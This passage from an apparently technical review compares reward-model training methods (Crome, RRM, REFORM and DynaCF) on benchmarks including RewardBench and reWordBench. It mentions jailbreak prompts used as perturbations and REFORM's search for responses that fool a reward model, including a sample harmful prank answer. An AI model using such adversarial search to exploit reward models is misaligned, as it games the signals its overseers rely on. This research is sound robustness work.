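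Crome beats RRM on Safety in all six combinations of starting model and reward model type, but on Chat Hard in only three. RRM trains directly on rejecting answers to other prompts, which probably helps on Chat Hard, where many rejected answers respond to a similar instruction rather than the one given.

On new pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome's pairwise model scored 74.0%, slightly below RRM at 75.2% and the ordinary reward model at 74.6%. The ordinary model may do well here because it relies on cues that work on data like its training set and fail elsewhere. Still, Crome's large gain on RewardBench did not make it better at judging the kind of ordinary responses it started from.

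RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, has a separate score for factual accuracy. Crome scored 65.3% on it, compared with 55.8% for RRM and 58.7% for the ordinary model. So the ties did not noticeably suppress fact-checking, perhaps because the pairs with degraded accuracy had a stronger opposite effect. Crome did worse than both on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

### Reworded responses and length

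reWordBench applies changes to RewardBench that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding spaces around punctuation or prepending a jailbreak prompt. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description because the original data was not public. Crome's pairwise model beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes, by 9.1 points on average.

Most of that average comes from four of the changes, three of them jailbreak prompts, which brought gains of 25 to 51 points. The median gain was 5.6. Crome also scored 31 points lower than RRM on one change, which appends the losing program to the winning one and vice versa. The added code never runs, so it doesn't affect which program is correct. But a reward model that penalizes faults anywhere in a response would penalize both.

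Crome does much better than RRM when the right answer is shorter. On the 761 RewardBench pairs where the gap is at least 100 tokens, Crome scored 83.2%, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary model 63.5%. Srivastava and colleagues present this as robustness to a cue they never targeted, but in the global warming example, Gemini's attributes included conciseness, which it degraded by padding the answer. Pairs like this directly teach a reward model that a longer answer can be worse.

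### Choosing among several responses

In best-of-N selection, Gemma-2-9B wrote several responses to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and each reward model picked one. When the reward models chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. This is good evidence that Crome transfers to ordinary responses, since one model wrote all the candidates and no one had degraded any of them.

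The results on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, are less encouraging. The table shows how often the picked response complied with a harmful request.

| Responses to choose from | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome is the safest of the three reward models, but choosing from more responses made the outcome less safe with all of them. This happened with Crome even though it scored 87% on RewardBench's Safety category.

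### Separating the rewrites from the ties

Srivastava and colleagues also trained Crome without ties, and with two other kinds of tie that keep the original question. In one, a model paraphrases an answer. In the other, it rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style.

If the labels on the paper's chart follow the order of its legend, these are the gains over RRM on RewardBench:

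| Training data | Gain over RRM |
|---|---|
| Degraded and improved pairs, no ties | 3.5 |
| Plus ties on unrelated questions | 5.4 |
| Plus paraphrase ties | 3.3 |
| Plus matched-content ties | 3.4 |
| Plus ties on unrelated questions and matched-content ties | 4.6 |

On this reading, the rewrites account for about two thirds of the gain and the ties on unrelated questions account for the rest. According to the text, every kind of tie worked better than none, but the chart doesn't seem to support this on RewardBench.

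On reWordBench, the matched-content ties did best, beating RRM by 12.5 points. This fits the argument about relevance, because a tie on the original question penalizes the reward model for relying on an artifact in the same setting where the model will later be used, and it can't avoid the penalty by checking relevance. However, these ties need another rewrite, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the content never matched perfectly, so some of the ties are wrong.

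Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, cut the average gain over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points, so the quality of the rewrites matters. The trained reward model also scored 2.9 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini itself, so it did more than copy Gemini's judgment. When the rewrites changed five superficial attributes, such as emoji and length, the scores dropped sharply.

### REFORM: looking for responses the reward model misjudges

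Crome relies on Gemini to identify the attributes that matter. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which needs no list of attributes and instead searches for responses that a particular reward model gets wrong.

REFORM starts with a reward model and a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, it takes the language model's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that leads to the lowest reward, with an extra term for fluency. The result should be a good response to which the reward model gives a low reward. To find bad responses with high rewards, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preference labels and picks the tokens that lead to the highest reward.

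Pathmanathan and Huang do this for the 5% of training pairs that are easiest for the reward model. They keep a new response only if the reward model misranks it, scoring a good response below the original rejected one or a bad response above the original chosen one. They then add the corrected pairs to the data and train a new reward model from scratch. The label depends on which language model wrote the response, just as it depends on the prompt in RLCD.

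In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. A refusal that REFORM generated scored −3.56, while a response suggesting dirt and cat litter scored 0.73. The refusal is better but full of garbled words, so labeling it as chosen also teaches the reward model to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a language model trained with this reward stays close to its starting point and won't learn to garble its own text.

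They tested the new reward models on responses with added padding or with harmful words capitalized, repeated or misspelled. REFORM's accuracy fell less on average than that of RRM or the original reward model, though it did slightly worse with capitalization. It also used far less data than RRM. On Anthropic's dataset, REFORM trained on 46,790 pairs and RRM on 340,296.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With 512 test pairs each, the drops are about three and nine pairs. Retraining from scratch was necessary, since continuing to train the old reward model on only the new pairs left it at 51.5% on BeaverTails, barely above chance.

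REFORM could suit constructed pairs well. If a reward model learned to penalize a harmless phrase, REFORM's search would tend to put that phrase into good responses, which would then enter the training data as chosen. But the search can find only phrases that the language model is already fairly likely to write.

### DynaCF: less weight for pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights existing training pairs instead of adding new ones. It uses rules to edit the chosen response without changing its meaning, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or an overconfident tone. Edits to mathematics and code must keep every number. If an edit changes the reward model's preference a lot, the model is probably relying on style in that pair, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight.

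Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and mₖ its lead after edit k. The sensitivity of a pair and its weight in the loss are

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the preference),

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversals. If the only edit reduces the lead from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the edit leaves the chosen response behind by 0.2, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

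The weights change as the reward model learns. On RM-Bench, a Qwen3-4B reward model scored 69.0% with ordinary training and 73.1% with DynaCF. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Fixing the weights before training lowered the overall score to 66.4%, because the reward model had not yet learned which cues to rely on. For Qwen3-8B, the overall score rose by 2.0 points.

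Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained on the edited responses as additional chosen responses. This reduced the 4B model's score from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when these pairs had more weight in the loss. Edits that work for diagnosing a reward model may be too flawed to train it on, and this may also be true of Crome's rewrites.

The DynaCF reward models were trained on human-labeled pairs, and the method would need changes to work on constructed ones. It edits only the chosen response, while the traces of an opposite prompt or a planted error are in the rejected response. Its rules also cover only familiar style features, such as formatting and length. If every pair contained the same artifact and the reward model relied on it equally in each, DynaCF would reduce all the weights by the same factor, which would leave the best reward model unchanged.
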